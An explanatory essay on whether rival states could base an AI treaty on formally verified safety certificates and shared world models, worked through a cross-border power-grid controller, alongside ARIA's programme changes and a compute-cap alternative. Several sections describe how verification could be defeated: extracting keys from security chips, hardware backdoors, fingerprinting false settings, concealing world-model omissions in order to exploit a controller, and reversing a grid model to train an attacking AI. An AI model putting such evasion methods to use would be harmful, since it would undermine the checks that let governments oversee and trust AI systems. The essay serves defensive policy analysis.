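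In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million strand that would have trained specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities. ARIA put the money into the modelling and proof tools. It later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, partly because its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available had proved false. If an attacker can run a similar AI without a gatekeeper, having a gatekeeper offers much less protection.

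Nora Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple, who became an adviser. In its new thesis of May 2026, ARIA judged that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely" and chose to focus on making society more resilient. It is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

This is fairly strong evidence about timing, because it comes from the organisation that had most hoped for a consensus. The programme never asked two rival states to try sharing a model, so this is weaker evidence about whether rivals could ever do so.

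### What a treaty would have to assume

The case for a treaty based on certificates depends on five claims:

1. Each state can check the proof for itself.
2. All the states accept the world model.
3. The model stays sound while the system is in use.
4. The system in use is the one that the proof describes.
5. The states can revise the model without renegotiating the treaty.

The treaty depends on all five being true. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 59%.

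Checking the proof is the easiest part, but a state also has to understand what has been proved. Dalrymple's plan uses a theory called infra-Bayesianism to combine probabilities with unknowns that have no assigned probability. Kolly and Segerie report a claim that only three people in the world fully understand the original work on it. A government without access to one of them could check the proof and still not know what it was accepting. For the grid, the two states could avoid this problem by using only ranges and sets of probabilities, which many engineers already know.

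A state may also want to keep part of the model secret. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. State A could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each relay setting, then prove that the controller meets the blackout limit for the settings behind those fingerprints. State B could check the proof, but A could have fingerprinted false settings. B's inspectors could ask A to reveal a large random sample of the settings and compare the sample with the installed equipment, while the other settings stayed secret.

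Accepting the world model is much harder than checking the proof, because a proof removes the need to trust a rival's calculations but not its factual claims. Bargaining is a poor way to settle facts. If state A puts the chance of a failure at 1% and state B puts it at 5%, a compromise of 3% may satisfy both delegations but is no more likely to be correct. The best reply to this objection is that the states don't have to agree on one model, since a proof can cover several. Whether any useful controller would meet the safety requirement under all of them then depends on how much the models differ.

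Even an accepted model can become unsound as equipment and behaviour change. The usual remedy is a runtime monitor with a fallback, but rival states would have to decide whose meters to trust. If each state has its own meters at both ends of every cross-border line, false readings there are easy to detect. Deeper inside a country, only the host has meters, and it could hide a problem or invent one. If either state could trigger the fallback, a suspicious government could at least withdraw from the arrangement without accusing anyone. The fallback would have to be safe for both states, or one could trigger it to harm the other.

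### Matching a proof to a machine

Dickson objected that nobody can easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Its circuits may have defects or a secret backdoor. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that cryptography can link the two, with help from special hardware. In a typical scheme, called remote attestation, the steps are as follows:

1. The certificate includes a fingerprint of the exact program that the verifier checked. Changing one character of the program would change the fingerprint.
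2. The controller's computer contains a security chip with a secret key. When the computer starts, the chip records the fingerprint of the program it loads.
3. The rival state sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprint. The random number prevents the host from replaying an old answer.
5. The rival checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one in the certificate.

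This works only if the chip is trustworthy, but the host might extract its key, or the manufacturer might have kept a copy. The chip also cannot detect a second device further down the cable that alters the controller's commands before they reach the switches. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the parties must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. It mentions flexHEG, a proposal for building checks into the hardware that runs AI.

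In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe remote attestation for AI chips as still at an early stage and say that owners could probably get around it if nobody knew where the chips were. A grid controller is an easier case, because both governments would know where its few computers are and could station inspectors beside them.

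The governments could also avoid relying on a single manufacturer. Each could build its own computer to run the same verified program, and the switches could act only on commands that both computers sent. A backdoor in one computer could then block a command but could not trigger a false one. Kolly and Segerie mention a similar idea, in which several AI policies have to agree before anything happens. However, either state could stop the controller by making its own computer disagree, so this arrangement also needs a safe fallback.

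The program can also differ from the mathematics in the proof. The proof may describe a neural network as an exact function, but processors round numbers, and different processors may round them differently. ARIA's original thesis included the "stretch goal" of turning a verified network into software with high assurance that it computes that exact function. Without this, two untampered computers might produce different results for a borderline command.

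### Changing the model after the treaty is signed

Crews change the grid every week, so the model would need frequent updates, and the states could not ask their parliaments to approve each one. But a government's approval of one version does not cover later changes. The United States objected to the seabed mining rules partly because it feared they could later be amended without its consent.

The open agency plan would partly address this, since its version control would record who approved each edit. ARIA's current thesis describes software that accepts an edit only if it comes with any required proof, identifies the constraint that two conflicting edits violate, and rechecks only what has changed. The treaty could then set the blackout limit and the procedure, and leave the model to a technical annex. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows some technical changes to its annexes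 to take effect if no member objects within 90 days.

Sound overapproximation suggests a rule for such an annex. Either state could safely make an edit alone if it only adds possible behaviours, because any proof that works for the new model also works for the old one. Both states should have to approve an edit that removes possible behaviours, because it could hide a danger.

This rule protects soundness but would make the model grow. A state that had turned against the project could keep adding hazards until no controller passed. The states could let each new hazard lapse after, say, six months unless its sponsor produced evidence for it. That would stop some sabotage, but it would also remove from the model real hazards for which nobody yet had evidence.

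### What makes rivals a special case

Even friendly countries would find it hard to write a good grid model, but rivals also have reasons to make the model worse or keep it from each other. An attacker could use a detailed model to choose targets.

A rival could use a detailed model of a power grid to train an AI to attack it. In the open agency plan, an AI system learns to run the grid by practising in the model, and reversing the goal could train an AI to black out the grid. A state could reduce this danger by sharing bounds instead of details, such as "no single fault disconnects more than 2,000 megawatts within a second". The rival would learn less from the bound, but the verifier would also have less information and might reject good controllers.

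The state that wants the controller would press for lenient assumptions, as banks did when their own estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. The other state could demand harsh assumptions to win concessions elsewhere. Neither would have to say anything it knew to be false, because the evidence on rare events is consistent with both sets of assumptions.

The state with the stronger AI could gain most by finding an omission in the world model and not disclosing it. It could then support a controller that it knew how to exploit, while the weaker state relied on the certificate. Suppose the model has 100 omissions, and state A's AI finds each with a probability of 90% and state B's with a probability of 50%, independently. On average, A will know of 45 omissions that B has missed, and B will know of five that A has missed. If B's AI improved to 80%, the number known only to A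 would fall to 18. The stronger state therefore has a reason not to share its best AI, and the weaker state has a reason to distrust a certificate even if its own auditors find no fault in it.

Each state could reward its auditors for reporting omissions from the world model to a joint body, but intelligence agencies would probably learn of the most valuable omissions first. Governments already keep some software flaws secret for their own use. A neutral auditor with access to the strongest AI would help more, if both states could agree on who it should be.

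Rival states may also disagree about social assumptions, which are hard to settle by measurement. One side may think that the other's operators would cut a cross-border line if their capital ordered it. Including that assumption in the model would be insulting, but omitting it might be dangerous. Language models are not a neutral way to settle this, since they may write different procedures when only the country's name changes. It would be more diplomatic, and safer, for the model to allow operators in both control rooms the same set of harmful actions. The verifier would then have to cover sabotage by either side, and nobody would have to predict it.

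### Four ways to arrange acceptance

| Arrangement | What a state accepts | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint model | A model that all the states helped to write | There is one verdict, and everyone can inspect the reasons for it | The states must share secrets and settle every dispute |
| Every party's own model | Any system that passes under all the models | The states can keep disagreeing about the facts | Any state can block a system by making its model harsher |
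| Mutual recognition | The other state's certificate | It is cheap, and secrets stay at home | Each state depends on the other's honesty and standards |
| A narrow physical model | A limited claim about machines that both can measure | The facts are relatively easy to check | The claim leaves out most of what could go wrong |

Suppose state A puts the yearly chance that a cross-border line fails between 0.001 and 0.01, while state B puts it between 0.005 and 0.05. They have agreed that the yearly chance of harm must not exceed 0.02. For each model, the worst case is

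highest chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm

If a policy turns every failure into harm, its worst-case probability of harm is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 in state A's model, where it passes, and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 in state B's model, where it fails. If the treaty requires the policy to pass under every party's model, the states reject it.

To satisfy both states, at most 40% of failures (0.02 / 0.05) may cause harm. The engineers therefore need a policy that contains at least 60% of failures, perhaps by keeping more spare capacity on other lines. The two states can then negotiate over who pays for that capacity, which is much easier than negotiating over how often lines fail.

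For a joint model, the two sides would have to merge their ranges. The original policy would pass if they kept only the values that both consider possible (0.005 to 0.01), but fail if they kept every value that either considers possible (0.001 to 0.05). Either model could accurately be described as combining both sides' estimates.

Better data could settle this dispute. If the states had records of similar lines covering 400 line-years, A's highest estimate would imply about four failures and B's about 20. But they would learn almost nothing from records of that length about an event that happens once in 1,000 years.

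Requiring a pass under every model gives each state a veto. If B raised its upper estimate to 1, a policy would have to contain 98% of all failures. A could ask B to use the same estimate when planning its own domestic grid, where exaggeration would cost B money. Private models would make such challenges harder, and each verdict would still reveal some information about them. In principle, yes-or-no verdicts on 20 well-chosen test policies could distinguish between about a million possible versions of a private model, so the states would have to limit the number of submissions.

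A policy can also pass under both states' models and still be dangerous if each state knows only half of the danger. Suppose a blackout requires faulty relays on both sides of the border, and each state knows that its own relays are faulty but assumes that the other's are sound. The policy is safe in each model but could cause a blackout on the real grid, where the relays on both sides are faulty. Mixing the models by assigning a probability to each does not help, because neither model includes faults on both sides. The verifier has to combine each state's description of its own half of the grid. That requires models whose parts fit together, and states that have built such models have already done most of the work of writing a joint one.

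Mutual recognition would avoid that work, as it did for the many countries that accepted the FAA's certificate for the 737 MAX. It suits systems whose failures affect only one country. On the shared grid, A would certify the policy in the example, and B would have to accept a risk that its own engineers put at up to 0.05, two and a half times the limit. Developers would also take their systems to whichever state had the more lenient model.

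A narrow physical model looks most achievable for rival states. They could try to prove that the controller never opens more than two cross-border lines within ten minutes, or that the switches act only on commands signed by both control rooms. The model would only have to cover the program, the processors and the switches. In the interview about the change of course, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a project of this kind, a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure that now communicate over the internet.

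Such a certificate would rule out some, but not all, of the ways a controller or an attacker could cause a large blackout. For the rest, the states could require the controller to pass a second test under each party's own model. Far fewer controllers would probably pass the second test, but the first would still be useful even if the states never agreed on the second.

### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

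No government is currently proposing a treaty based on certified world models. The most prominent plan for an AI agreement comes from Britain, which will hold the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that the prime minister was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

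- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these requires a proof or a common world model. The third comes closest, because governments would have to agree on what the experts check and whose experts count as independent. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Standards for recording a system's assumptions and domain of validity would be a modest addition, and countries could adopt them without accepting each other's models. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could narrow the gap between strong and weak auditors, although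 China may not regard an institute run by a close American ally as neutral.

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. This strengthens the case for research on guarantees but does not make any particular world model more accurate. Britain also has little domestic law to offer as an example. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law.

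Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain needs the United States and China on board. But since October 2022 the United States has required licences for exporting advanced AI chips to China. This rule would complicate a shared certificate because Chinese auditors, with less computing power, would probably find fewer omissions, and Chinese officials would have more reason to distrust a scheme that relied on American security chips.

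Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become feasible only in a crisis. A crisis could persuade governments to sign, but it would leave little time for validation. The acid rain model took about ten years to become the basis of a protocol. For rivals to use a shared model in an emergency, their engineers would have to write and test much of it beforehand, while their governments are still unwilling to commit.

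### A cap on computing power

A treaty could instead limit how much computation developers use to train AI. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Inspectors would count and watch chips. This would avoid most disputes over world models, because the states would not have to agree on how an AI system affects power grids, diseases or people.

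An agreement to limit computing power for AI would still depend on a rough model of how computing power relates to danger, and that relationship is changing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation system with an unmonitored run. They would therefore also restrict some AI research, which may be harder to monitor than chips. Each side would also suspect the other of hiding chips, so Scher and colleagues propose locating existing chips and banning clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities.

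The cap would block beneficial systems along with dangerous ones, and Scher and colleagues accept that it would end the United States' lead in AI. It also would not establish whether a permitted system was safe for a particular job. A small controller trained far below the threshold could still black out a grid that two countries share.
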